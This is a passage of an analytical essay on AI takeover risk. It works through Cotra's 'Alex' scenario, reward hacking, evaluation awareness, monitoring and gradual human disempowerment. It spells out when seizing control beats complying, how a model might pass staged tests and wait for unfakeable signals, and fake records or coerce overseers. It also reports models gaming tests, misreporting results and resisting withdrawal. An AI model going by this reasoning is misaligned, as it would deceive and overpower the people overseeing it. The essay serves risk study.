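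Freezing the model also doesn't undo what Alex learned earlier. If rewards for results in the lab phase have taught Alex to make the record look good, its copies can keep doing so without further training. Magma would gain some safety, but the frozen model would fall behind as its copies changed the world around them. Cursor adopted live training because simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones, and Magma's competitors would have the same reason to keep training.

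### Results that are hard to fake

Another reply is to keep outcome-based reward but use only measures that Alex can't fake, which would remove the second term from the reward. For a proof in Lean, that term is close to zero. Baldo and colleagues note that training can continue for much longer on rewards a program can verify than on imitations of human preference.

Most automatic checks are much weaker than that. Cursor trained a later model, Composer 2.5, partly by deleting features from working programs and rewarding the model when the code it wrote to replace them passed the tests. The company reports that creating such tasks on a large scale led to unexpected cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two closely related DeepSeek models on identical tasks and found that the one trained with reinforcement learning cheated substantially more often. MIRI's *The State of Reward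 Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by a nonprofit that has long warned of takeover, describes agents that write the expected answers into their programs or interfere with the tests. It cites a finding that 72 per cent of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's written reasoning. Developers can use that reasoning to catch cheating for as long as models keep writing such rationales down.

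Developers repair tests after someone finds a flaw, but better models find flaws that earlier ones missed. Anthropic said in 2026 that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training tasks that reward misbehaviour, and that such cheating becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

Even an accurate measure can reward the wrong thing. Suppose Alex earns the Tulsa factory's profit by cutting spare stock to almost nothing, which saves money every quarter until a supplier fails. Auditors would find nothing wrong with the accounts, because the profit is real. Cotra uses a similar example, in which a supply chain becomes more efficient from day to day but less able to survive a rare crisis. Magma could delay part of the reward for ten years to see whether the savings lasted, but Alex would have made many more decisions by then.

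### Paying to keep judging the process

Magma could instead refuse to reward anything its evaluators don't understand. In mathematics, the main drawback seems to be extra labour rather than lost accuracy. Uesato and colleagues needed hundreds of tokens of human work per problem for full solutions, and at most four for final answers. OpenAI later found that rewarding individual steps produced a much more reliable judge of mathematical solutions, but did not know whether the result would hold in other fields.

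Process-based rewards can go wrong too. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model to write human-like critiques. Late in training, the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell, because the model had learned to repeat the same critique many times. The drop in outcome reward revealed the fault in the process reward, which is a good reason to keep measuring outcomes even when they don't determine the reward.

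The larger drawback is limiting Alex to what people can follow. Uesato and colleagues use chip layout as an example. Anyone can reward a layout for its area and power use, but rewarding the individual design choices requires expertise in chip design. If Alex finds a strange layout that works better than any human design, an evaluator who rewards only sensible-looking steps will mark it down. The better Alex becomes relative to its evaluators, the more performance Magma gives up by requiring their approval. AI-assisted oversight could reduce that loss, but only if the assistants are honest.

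Ought described a compromise in which people decide which actions look reasonable, and a predictor trained on long-term results chooses among them. In Tulsa, managers might approve any output between 35,000 and 45,000 widgets and let the predictor pick the exact number. They would never include false accounts among the options, so rewarding results could not teach Alex to produce them through that choice. This works as long as the managers know what a reasonable output is. Once they don't, they can either keep the old range and lose profit to competitors, or widen it because the copies' results have been good.

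## When seizing control pays better than complying

Alex can raise a reward for results by doing better work, by making the record look better, or by seizing whatever determines the reward. In the lab, the third option is worth almost nothing because an attempt would fail. After deployment, the copies of Alex multiply and people understand less of what the copies do. The chance of success therefore rises until an attempt has a higher expected reward than complying, even if Alex's aims stay the same.

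### The threshold

Cotra makes this argument in words, but a little algebra shows what it depends on. Let $R_c$ be the reward for complying, which in Alex's case includes playing the training game. Let $R_{\max}$ be the reward after a successful takeover and $R_f$ the reward after a failed one. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it has the higher expected reward when $pR_{\max} + (1-p)R_f$ is greater than $R_c$, which means

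$$p > \frac{R_c-R_f}{R_{\max}-R_f}$$

Suppose complying earns 80 and a successful takeover earns 100:

| Reward after a failed attempt | Chance of success at which an attempt pays | Risk of failure worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% |
| −100 | 90% | 10% |
| −1,000 | 98% | 2% |

Magma can't remove Alex's incentive to seize control by giving it the maximum reward of 100 whenever it complies. Training improves Alex by giving more reward for better results, so it wouldn't work if every result earned the maximum. Evaluators also make mistakes, so some good work will earn less than it should. Cotra concludes that Alex could always get more reward by controlling the reward itself than by earning it from people.

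If, however, Alex fooled its evaluators well enough to earn 99 without a takeover, the threshold in the first row would rise from 80 to 99 per cent. Weak oversight therefore makes a takeover easier but also leaves Alex less to gain from one. This is only mildly reassuring, because people might discover the deception and correct the rewards, which Alex could rule out only by taking control.

### How punishment breeds patience

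A harsher penalty raises the chance of success needed for an attempt to pay, but never to 100 per cent, because the penalty applies only when the attempt fails. Suppose that after deployment the chance of failure halves every month. A penalty of 1,000 would then delay the attempt by about three and a half months compared with no penalty, and each further month of delay would require doubling the gap between $R_{\max}$ and $R_f$. The delay could be valuable if people used it well, and the penalty would prevent the attempt if the chance of success never reached 98 per cent. But if the AI did make an attempt, it would be much more likely to succeed than with no penalty.

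Training on failed attempts could have a similar effect even if Alex never did this calculation. If Magma caught Alex bypassing its security, Cotra expects the company to return to the penalties and staged temptations that removed visible misconduct in the lab. But every example would come from an attempt that people caught in time, so training would mostly remove the tendency to act on poor odds. Copies that act on a 50 per cent chance of success would fail half the time and give Magma something to punish, while copies that wait for a 99 per cent chance would fail once in a hundred attempts.

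In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky gives an everyday example. Someone asks an AI assistant to buy a great television for a great price, and the assistant finds that deceptive emails or hacking would help. The company that trains the assistant will probably train this behaviour away where it can detect it. Where it can't, the assistant still gets a good price and a good rating, so the training rewards deception that nobody notices.

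Punishing Alex for trying to seize control might teach it to avoid all such attempts, even ones that would succeed, rather than only those likely to fail. In experiments where models learned to cheat on programming tasks, the effects spread to misconduct unrelated to programming, and a lesson against seizing control might spread just as widely. Magma would have trouble telling which lesson Alex had learned, since both would make the attempts stop.

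### The end of the episode

The argument is weakest on how far into the future Alex values reward. Its training encourages it to care only about reward in the current episode. If it does, control that lasts for years is worth no more to it than control that lasts until the episode ends, and a copy with a week left in its episode would gain nothing from a takeover that took a month.

Suppose instead that rewards count over $n$ periods. A successful takeover earns $R_{\max}$ in each of them. A failed one earns $R_f$ for one period, after which Magma carries on as before and Alex goes back to earning $R_c$. An attempt then pays when

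$$p > \frac{R_c-R_f}{n(R_{\max}-R_c)+R_c-R_f}$$

With 100 periods and no penalty, complying earns 8,000 in total, success earns 10,000 and failure earns 7,920. The threshold is 80 divided by 2,080, or about 4 per cent. Longer horizons lower it at every level of punishment:

| Periods that count | $R_f=0$ | $R_f=-100$ | $R_f=-1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 10 | 29% | 47% | 84% |
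| 100 | 4% | 8% | 35% |

Discounting can also set the horizon. If rewards continue indefinitely but each period counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, $n$ in the formula becomes $1/(1-\gamma)$. A discount factor of 0.99 gives the same thresholds as 100 periods, and 0.9 gives the same as 10. Magma could make takeover less attractive by discounting future rewards more steeply, but Alex would then also neglect the long-term results of its ordinary work.

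The 4 per cent figure depends on Alex losing little when an attempt fails. If Magma responded to a failed attempt by retiring Alex for good, Alex would earn nothing in any of the 100 periods and the threshold would return to 80 per cent. Permanent shutdown would therefore deter Alex much more than a penalty of 1,000 followed by normal operation, provided Alex expected Magma to go through with it.

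A low threshold might not make Alex act early, because it could comply now and try later. Suppose the chance of success is 10 per cent today and will be 60 per cent in ten periods. With no penalty for failure, trying today has an expected total of 8,128, slightly more than complying throughout, while waiting ten periods and then trying has an expected total of 9,048. Alex would try early only if it expected to lose the opportunity. If Magma were going to replace Alex after one more period, complying would earn 80 and a successful takeover could still earn 10,000, so even a 1 per cent chance would be worth taking. AI companies replace their models often, which might provoke early attempts that people could still stop.

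Alex might not have such a long horizon. Long episodes are slow and expensive to train on, so a company in a hurry might produce a short-sighted model. But Magma wants Alex to run long research projects, and the company's own safety measures make it less clear when an episode ends. If researchers can lower a reward months later, the reward depends on who controls the records then. Cotra imagines Alex keeping its rewards high "indefinitely", which goes beyond the quantity that training maximises. She acknowledges that it isn't clear exactly what maximising reward would mean after deployment. Her argument is much stronger if Alex cares about something that outlasts the episode.

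### Three meanings of reward

"Reward" could refer to several things in the world, since a reward passes through people's minds and hands before a computer records it. Cotra considers three of them and argues that a powerful enough Alex could secure any of them better by taking control:

| What Alex tries to secure | How taking control would secure it |
|---|---|
| The number that a Magma datacentre finally records | Seize the datacentre, edit the number and keep people from changing it back |
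| People entering a high number | Take those people hostage, force them to enter it and prevent a rescue |
| People believing, in the long run, that Alex is doing well | Control everything they can see of its work, or change their beliefs directly |

Alex might have to take over the world to keep control of a reward number stored in one datacentre. People outside could cut the building's power or bomb it, so Alex would have to be able to stop them. Seizing the datacentre before then would leave Alex unable to protect what it had gained.

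Under the third meaning, a takeover could be hard to recognise. When people asked for logs or bug reports, Alex could show them impressive records unrelated to what was happening. Cotra notes that this is easier to imagine if Alex has already written nearly all the datacentre's code and designed most of its hardware. Such a takeover might begin with small improvements to reports and have no clear starting point. She also lists much cruder methods, including drugs, brain surgery and killing the people who are harder to fool.

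None of the three meanings depends on whether the work is good. If Alex cared about people having accurate beliefs about its work, fake records would defeat its purpose. That goal would be close to what Magma wanted, but training can't easily favour it over the third meaning because evaluators give the same reward for work they wrongly believe is good.

### Models that want something else

Some researchers object that reward shapes a model without becoming its goal. A program that learns to play Go by reward doesn't consider hacking the computer that keeps score, since doing so would only distract it from the game. Cotra finds it very plausible that Alex would have motives other than reward. She compares this to evolution, which selected people for reproductive success but left them wanting companionship, money and prestige. The Go example applies less well to Alex, because Magma deliberately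 trains it to plan inventively across every field, including computer security and AI research.

She argues that other motives would usually favour takeover too. Magma would be trying to control something like a technologically advanced alien species, using rewards to change what the copies want and deciding which ones keep running. Whatever the copies wanted, they could probably get more of it without this interference. Karnofsky similarly argues that almost any aim is easier to achieve for a system that nobody can turn off and that controls more resources. He means "aim" in the sense that a chess program aims for checkmate, so the argument doesn't require human-like ambition or resentment.

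The formula still works if the rewards stand for how well each outcome serves Alex's aims. Suppose Alex mostly wants to solve interesting problems, and Magma already supplies as many as it can handle. Complying might then be worth 99 out of 100, and a takeover would be the better choice only if success were almost certain or its benefits lasted a very long time. If Alex wanted to convert as much matter as possible into computers, complying might be worth almost nothing. The argument therefore applies much better to ambitious aims than to modest ones, and Karnofsky claims danger only for aims that are both unintended and ambitious. Companies that push models to achieve as much as possible may make ambitious aims more likely.

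Cotra accepts that Alex might also want to help people, and considers this more likely than an arbitrary aim such as making paperclips, because helpfulness would have earned reward early in training. But a helpful Alex that was always honest would have earned less than one that played the training game, so to keep its aim, Alex would have had to manipulate evaluators as skilfully as a model that cared only about reward. Many other early drives, such as curiosity or a preference for finishing tasks quickly, could lead to exactly the same behaviour, and she sees no reason to expect training to settle on the helpful one.

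That reply shows that Alex's good behaviour is poor evidence of good aims, but it is less convincing as an estimate of what Alex's aims would be. Some motives that fit the training data are more likely to develop than others. Alex first learned from human writing and then spent much of its training helping people, which might make helpfulness more likely than most of the alternatives. Cotra thinks it would be risky to count on this, and she is right even if a helpful Alex is fairly likely.

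Another hope is that Alex would object morally to seizing power, whatever else it wanted. Most people have ambitions they would not kill for, so perhaps ruthless models would be rare too. Cotra replies that most people are not under the nearly absolute control of a group that doesn't share their values. People in that position could rebel without being psychopaths. She thinks Alex's morality might make it limit the harm done during a takeover, but that only an extreme form of rule-following would make it leave people in charge.

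Unlike punishment, moral objections count against successful attempts as well as failed ones. Suppose Alex's aversion to seizing control subtracts $m$ from the value of any attempt. In the one-period example, an $m$ above 20 would remove the incentive completely, because even certain success would be worth less than complying, which no penalty for failure can achieve. But over 100 periods $m$ would have to exceed 2,000, so an aversion strong enough for short projects might be too weak when control would last for decades. A rule that Alex never weighed against its other aims would work over any period. Such a rule may be extreme, as Cotra suggests, but people expect roughly the same of an army that could overthrow the elected government it obeys.

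### The treacherous turn

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how an AI system might cooperate only while it is weak, and he called this a "treacherous turn". In his account, a weak system behaves well because people would stop it if it didn't, and once it is strong enough it acts against them without warning. Cotra's 2022 scenario adds an explanation of how ordinary training could produce such a system and why deployment would make it strong enough.

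Alex could make a treacherous turn without any change in its goals. If it would attempt a takeover only when the chance of success was above 80 per cent, it would comply at 79 per cent and make the attempt at 81. A long record of good behaviour is therefore weak evidence about what Alex would do later, because a disloyal model would also have complied while a takeover was unlikely to succeed. Cotra fears that optimists and pessimists could look at the same record for years and draw opposite conclusions. When researchers train away a fault and it doesn't come back, optimists conclude that training works, while pessimists point out that a model waiting for a better chance would behave the same way.

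The same reasoning limits what tests can show. Magma can't put civilisation at real risk to test Alex, so it has to stage an opportunity that looks real. If Alex would count falling for a staged opportunity as a failed attempt, its chance of success can't be higher than the chance that the opportunity is real. In the one-period example with no penalty, Alex would seize even a perfect opportunity only if it were at least 80 per cent sure that the opportunity was real. Over 100 periods, that threshold would fall to about 4 per cent. If Alex thought the chance was 1 per cent, it would pass the test whatever its aims were.

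Staged opportunities can still deter Alex if they continue after deployment. Suppose Alex can't tell Magma's fake opportunities from real ones, and half of those it sees are fake. An opportunity that would have a 90 per cent chance of success if real then has only a 45 per cent chance. But Alex could wait for a sign that Magma can't fake. Cotra mentions Paul Christiano's example of somebody factoring an extremely large number. Anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors together, but finding them would take far more computing than a company would use on a test. Alex could expect somebody to do it eventually and comply until then.

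### Models that recognise tests

In 2022 this was a prediction about future models. Researchers now often find that models can recognise a test, an ability they call "evaluation awareness". Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that one scenario was probably fictional.

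Anthropic also looks for signs that its models suspect a test without saying so. An investigator uses tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge then scores whether treating the situation as a test influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found such influence in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This matters because suspecting a test doesn't make a model less safe if it would behave the same way without the suspicion.

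There is some evidence that behaviour has begun to change. In a quick experiment that peralice (2026) describes in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, two Anthropic models worked on a task with a tempting way to cheat. Sometimes the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark that measures behaviour:

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
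|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 also cheated less than other models across a wider set of such traps, in about 10 per cent of attempts compared with about 30 per cent for the next best model. But it sometimes misreported the numbers in its own solutions, and it still exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap. These results are what one would expect if training had taught the model to avoid traps more than to avoid cheating. The work took a couple of days, however, and peralice calls the results very tentative. They also concern shortcuts on programming tasks, which are a long way from takeover.

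OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it correctly what the test measured improved its score substantially, and telling it incorrectly lowered it. This is evidence against the idea that models behave well only when they suspect a test. It is less reassuring about future tests, because a model that gets better at guessing what a test measures should also score better without becoming safer in use.

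Models can also mistake reality for a test. During a hacking evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation for the UK government's AI Security Institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model says it believes it is in a simulation. A model this bad at telling tests from reality would probably be a poor judge of when to attempt a takeover. It might reveal its aims too early, but it could also do great harm while treating its situation as a test.

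Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, calls it "very unlikely" that the company's models have severe misalignment that is both hidden and present across most situations. The company bases this partly on experience with its earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training processes. However, it acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. The earlier models also never had a real chance to take over.

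Researchers can try to get around the problem by changing a model's internal activity during a test, for instance to suppress signs that it recognises the test, and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals because a deceptive model that recognises tests could look harmless until deployment. This method could reveal whether a model behaves well because it recognises the test, but it could not place the model in a situation where takeover would really succeed.

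That leaves watching what models do in real use, usually by having another AI system read their actions and written reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that several of the properties this method relies on are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

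## Why dependence makes control hard to take back

Even if monitoring works and Magma learns that some copies of Alex have been hiding part of what they do, the company still has to stop them. Its researchers might not understand the copies' work well enough to know which ones to stop. They might understand it but depend on the copies too much to stop them. Or they might give the order and find that the copies can defeat anyone who tries to carry it out.

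These problems need different remedies. Better tools for reading a model's reasoning help with the lack of understanding, and trained staff and substitute systems help with dependence, but neither does much about copies that can already overpower people. Paul Christiano separated dependence from superior force in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research. He imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workers could also stop them from taking it back. People can become dependent long before AI workers can overpower them. For example, a city relies too heavily on its power stations to turn them off for a month, even though the stations can't resist.

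### How stopping becomes unaffordable

Suppose the people in charge think there is a probability $p$ that leaving Alex running will lead to a disaster that costs them $D$. If stopping Alex costs $C$, it is worth doing when

$$p > \frac{C}{D}$$

If a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm and stopping the model would do 10, a risk of disaster above 1 per cent is enough to justify stopping. If people come to depend on the model and the harm from stopping rises to 500, the risk must be above 50 per cent. Dependence therefore raises the standard of evidence for acting, and the evidence against a model that hides its aims may never be strong.

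A takeover would do so much damage that $C/D$ should stay small even in an economy that depends on AI. But a company bears the full cost of its shutdown and only part of the damage to everyone else. If Magma counted only a tenth of that damage, the risk needed to justify stopping would rise from 1 per cent to 10 per cent. With the higher shutdown cost, no level of risk would justify stopping.

$C$ rises partly because of competition. With time horizons doubling as fast as METR found, a company that stopped for a year while its rivals continued would fall behind by a factor of ten. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly argues that a government that removed AI from its military would endanger the country's security, so it would have little choice but to keep relying on automated defences.

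Human skills can also disappear, sometimes before AI can do the work, because people and companies stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". If a profession takes ten years to learn and students stop entering it now, the shortage of new experts will appear in ten years, and training replacements will then take another ten. Meanwhile, a company that stops hiring and loses a tenth of its experienced staff each year will have fewer than half of them left after seven years.

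Taking back control is even harder when many services rely on the same model. A hospital that loses its AI scheduling system can go back to telephones and paper if its suppliers, bank and electricity company are working normally. If they have all lost the same model, each may need the others to recover first. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this "irreversible entanglement" and says people reach it through small, sensible decisions that each save time or money. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) adds that AI may make the world so complicated that the only workable answer to each new problem is to rely on AI even more.

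The people deciding whether to stop Alex might also have to rely on Alex for their evidence. Copies would write the incident reports, estimate the cost of a shutdown and advise on whether to go ahead. A dishonest model could understate $p$ and exaggerate $C$. Magma could check the estimate of $C$ by switching off the copies in one department for a day, but that would reveal little about the effects of six months without them.

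### From Christiano's 2019 essay to the obsolescence regime

Christiano had described much of this in his March 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He began with results that improve only on paper, as when police reduce reported crime by discouraging people from reporting it. He argued that AI would make society far better at pursuing whatever it can measure. For a while, people would notice the bad results and correct the measures, but eventually the corrections would become too complicated for people to work out without AI.

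At that point, some countries might slow down, but Christiano expected them to fall behind quickly, economically and militarily. Others would struggle to agree that anything was wrong, because people really would be getting richer for a while. He thought there might never be a moment when most people recognised that things had gone badly wrong.

The second half of the essay adds AI systems that seek influence. Early on, such systems gain it by being useful and looking harmless. Some of them occasionally fail badly. For example, an automated company might take its customers' money and disappear. People fix these failures, but if they are good at fixing small ones, they may never see a medium-sized failure that would persuade them to adopt a larger remedy. Eventually society relies so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Influence-seeking systems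 then have less reason to cooperate, and a war, natural disaster or cyberattack could set off such a failure.

This resembles Cotra's takeover threshold, but Christiano's story depends more on people's inability to manage without the machines and less on the machines' strength. His remedy would be a large, deliberate effort to reduce dependence, which he expected to be very expensive.

Christiano also wrote that faster AI progress makes wide deployment less likely, and that if progress were fast enough, the same problems would occur inside an AI lab. That helps explain why dependence plays such a small part in the 2022 scenario. In a footnote to that scenario, Cotra expects only about two to five years between the deployment of millions of copies and the technology for a galaxy-scale civilisation. Companies could build their operations around Alex in that time, but a generation of doctors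 would not have retired.

Her footnote about shutting Alex down is mainly about competition, but she adds that the system a rival deployed instead might be even more dangerous. A company that cared about safety could therefore persuade itself that keeping Alex running was the responsible choice, and its rivals could sincerely make the same argument about their own systems.

Cotra's 2023 post *What we're doing here*, the first in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, considers a future in which AI makes all the most important decisions. She calls this the "obsolescence regime". In this regime, a company whose managers insisted on making their own decisions would lose to companies that deferred to AI, and a country whose generals insisted on making their own would lose wars.

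The obsolescence regime involves both deference to AI systems and dependence on them, but either can occur without the other. A company can defer to a model's judgement and still be able to drop it tomorrow. A factory can depend on control software even though its engineers understand every rule in it. In this regime, people can't check the AI systems' decisions, and taking back the decision-making would do too much harm. The AI systems may still be loyal, but people would have no good way to respond if they weren't.

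### Losing control without a hostile model

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no AI system ever tried to take it. They think the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The systems also need people to function, so they work less well if they neglect them. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of national output, and for over a century about 60 per cent of output has gone to pay for labour.

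If AI did most of the work, both kinds of influence would weaken. Strikes would achieve little, and people without wages would have less to spend. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further automation, so people who lost economic influence would lose influence elsewhere too.

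The armed forces are a particularly serious case. Governments have always needed people to carry out their orders, and an army that never refuses an order removes a check on whoever gives it, whether a person or an AI system. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war in the past. It asks whether AI weapons could leave room for people to disobey and, if they are too dangerous to allow that, whether anyone should build them.

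Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose their share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The relative kind would be easy to miss. Suppose people's spending starts at 70 per cent of the economy and grows by 3 per cent a year, while the economy grows by 20 per cent:

| Years | Total growth in people's spending | People's share of the economy |
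|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70% |
| 10 | 34% | 15% |
| 20 | 81% | 3% |

People would be 81 per cent richer after 20 years, but almost none of what the economy produced would be for them. Absolute disempowerment could follow if AI companies outbid people for land and energy. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) had described a similar outcome, in which a group of corporations could sustain and expand an economy without people, leaving humanity with nothing to trade for better treatment.

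The weakest part of the argument is the claim that states serve people largely because states need them. Pensioners do little paid work, but they can still vote and often benefit from doing so. Norway has remained democratic while earning a great deal from oil, although it was already a democracy when it found the oil. These cases show that institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. But pensioners live in countries where other people still work, police the streets and serve in the army, so their example doesn't show what happens when almost nobody's work is needed.

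Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks their paper is excellent and doesn't know of a good solution either.

### Whether honest AI advisers would be enough

One reply is that people would still own the companies and elect the governments, and could use AI advisers loyal to them. Christiano imagined investors whose advisers manipulate them into thinking they have had an impact. An honest adviser would instead tell an investor what the company was really doing, and warn a voter that a proposed law would make later votes matter less. People wouldn't need to understand the economy, just as a company's owners don't need to understand its engineering.

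Ownership also affects the figures in the table. People who owned a constant share of the AI companies and reinvested their profits could grow their wealth as fast as the economy. But most people own few shares, and a voter's influence depends on officials respecting election results. If officials no longer needed the public's taxes or labour, voters might only learn from good advice how little they could do. The reply therefore works best for people who already have wealth or power, and their keeping control would be very different from humanity keeping it.

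Loyal advisers could also give each client advice that is bad for all of them together. Suppose each of ten companies gains 10 by removing human managers from its decisions, but each removal also reduces human control, which leaves every company worse off by 2. A company that removes its managers is better off by 8 than if it had kept them, whatever the others do. If all ten remove them, each gains 10 but loses 20, and so ends up worse off by 10.

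Loyal advisers would see this problem too, and could help their clients negotiate a way out. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes an agreement that Daniel Kokotajlo proposed in 2026. The United States and China would ban rapid progress driven by automated AI research, open the work of frontier training centres to inspection, and let companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability. If both sides complied, each would gain less from the other slowing down. If people had to withdraw one company's model, similar models from other companies could also replace it, as long as they didn't share its fault.

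How much loyal advisers help depends mostly on whether people who can see the problem could agree on limits and enforce them. People have sometimes done this with weapons and pollution, though usually slowly and incompletely. None of this helps in Cotra's scenario, because the obvious adviser there is another copy of Alex.

### Dependence so far

The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths in the bowel. In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval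 1.6 to 10.5).

The researchers did not assign the examinations at random, so differences between patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall. The doctors could still do the job, and practice without AI might restore their skill. Their loss of skill is much less than dependence in Cotra's sense, but it suggests that even experienced people can lose skill within months. Hospitals that keep doctors as a backup for AI may need to have them work without it regularly.

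People who are still learning may never acquire the skill. The Third Bit's *When the Algorithm Comes for You* cites Anthropic research in which junior engineers who relied heavily on AI for programming finished at about the same speed as others but understood their work much less well when tested afterwards. A company that looked only at finished work would not see the difference until it needed those engineers to work without AI.

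In February 2026, as Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* discusses, the US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain threat after the company refused to drop its limits on the use of Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but gave the military six months to phase them out. Officials evidently thought an immediate stop would be disruptive. However, large organisations often need months to replace ordinary software, and the military could turn to models from other companies. It depended on a supplier, and nobody proposed that it manage without AI. In Cotra's scenario, rival models might have the same fault as Alex, so switching supplier might not help.

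Users' attachment to GPT-4o made it difficult to withdraw. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, many ChatGPT users protested that they had lost a companion or a way of working, and the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day. The protests only delayed the withdrawal by six months, and no essential service relied on the model. Christiano had expected many people to sympathise with AI systems in a conflict. A model with the goal of staying in use could deliberately try to win the kind of defenders that GPT-4o gained without any plan.

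### What AI systems still need from people

AI systems also depend on people. They need chips, electricity and repairs, and people still do much of the physical work of providing them. If people can refuse to do that work, they have a powerful way to resist a takeover, and an AI system that killed everyone would soon stop running.

In a January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defined the point at which this protection ends as the arrival of a self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots they need, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to mine quartz, make chips from it, maintain the power supply and eventually invent replacements for whatever ran out. The definition depends on deployment as well as ability, because a model that could run a power station isn't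 self-sufficient if people still operate all the power stations. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks this is much too soon. In his debate with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he gives it less than a 10 per cent chance of happening within 20 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of never happening, with a median of 50 years. His scepticism comes partly from reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he wrote that small delivery robots seemed about to spread everywhere because they worked well and looked useful. The company that makes them has since grown a lot, but the robots still aren't everywhere.

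Cotra suspects that poor control software is the main thing holding humanoid robots back, and that better AI could fix it in existing robots. Lee thinks the robots' bodies also aren't good enough, especially the hands, and that they wear out too quickly. Durability matters a great deal because the number of working robots is roughly annual production multiplied by lifespan in years. A factory that makes a million robots a year can sustain 10 million if they last ten years, but only about 19,000 if they last a week and nobody can repair them.

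The forecast also depends on how many robots are needed. If factories made 10,000 durable robots this year and doubled their output every year, they would have made a million by the seventh year and 100 million by the fourteenth. Cotra suggests millions of bodies for an AI population of reasonable size, while Lee suggests 100 million or a billion robots. At the same rate of growth, that difference alone could turn a forecast of less than ten years into a much longer one.

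Lee also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have a strong financial reason to train AI on this kind of work, and that more capable systems will learn faster by trial and error. She also thinks very advanced AI might bypass robots by inventing tiny self-reproducing machines. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades too.

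Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a physical job and hire a person for the rest, since this is usually cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. His case is persuasive, but a takeover doesn't require AI to do all physical work. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly control the world while still relying on people for important physical tasks. Lee accepts that a society in which AI made all the high-level decisions, and people with cameras and earpieces followed its instructions, might be possible a decade or more before robots could replace those people, though he hopes they wouldn't put up with it.

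People's ability to stop a takeover by refusing to work depends on how many of them the AI systems need and what those people know. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems rely on tens of millions of people. If the number fell to a few thousand, bribing or threatening them would be much easier. Lee doubts that it will fall that far, because the work is spread across the world, and a mine in Chile needs somebody in Chile. But even tens of millions of people can't stop a takeover that they haven't noticed. They would also have to stop work together, which would be harder if AI systems were running the shops, banks and hospitals that they and their families use, as they might be. If Lee is right, people will keep this leverage for decades, but they could become less able to use it as they grow more dependent on AI.

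### Whether slow adoption leaves time to change course

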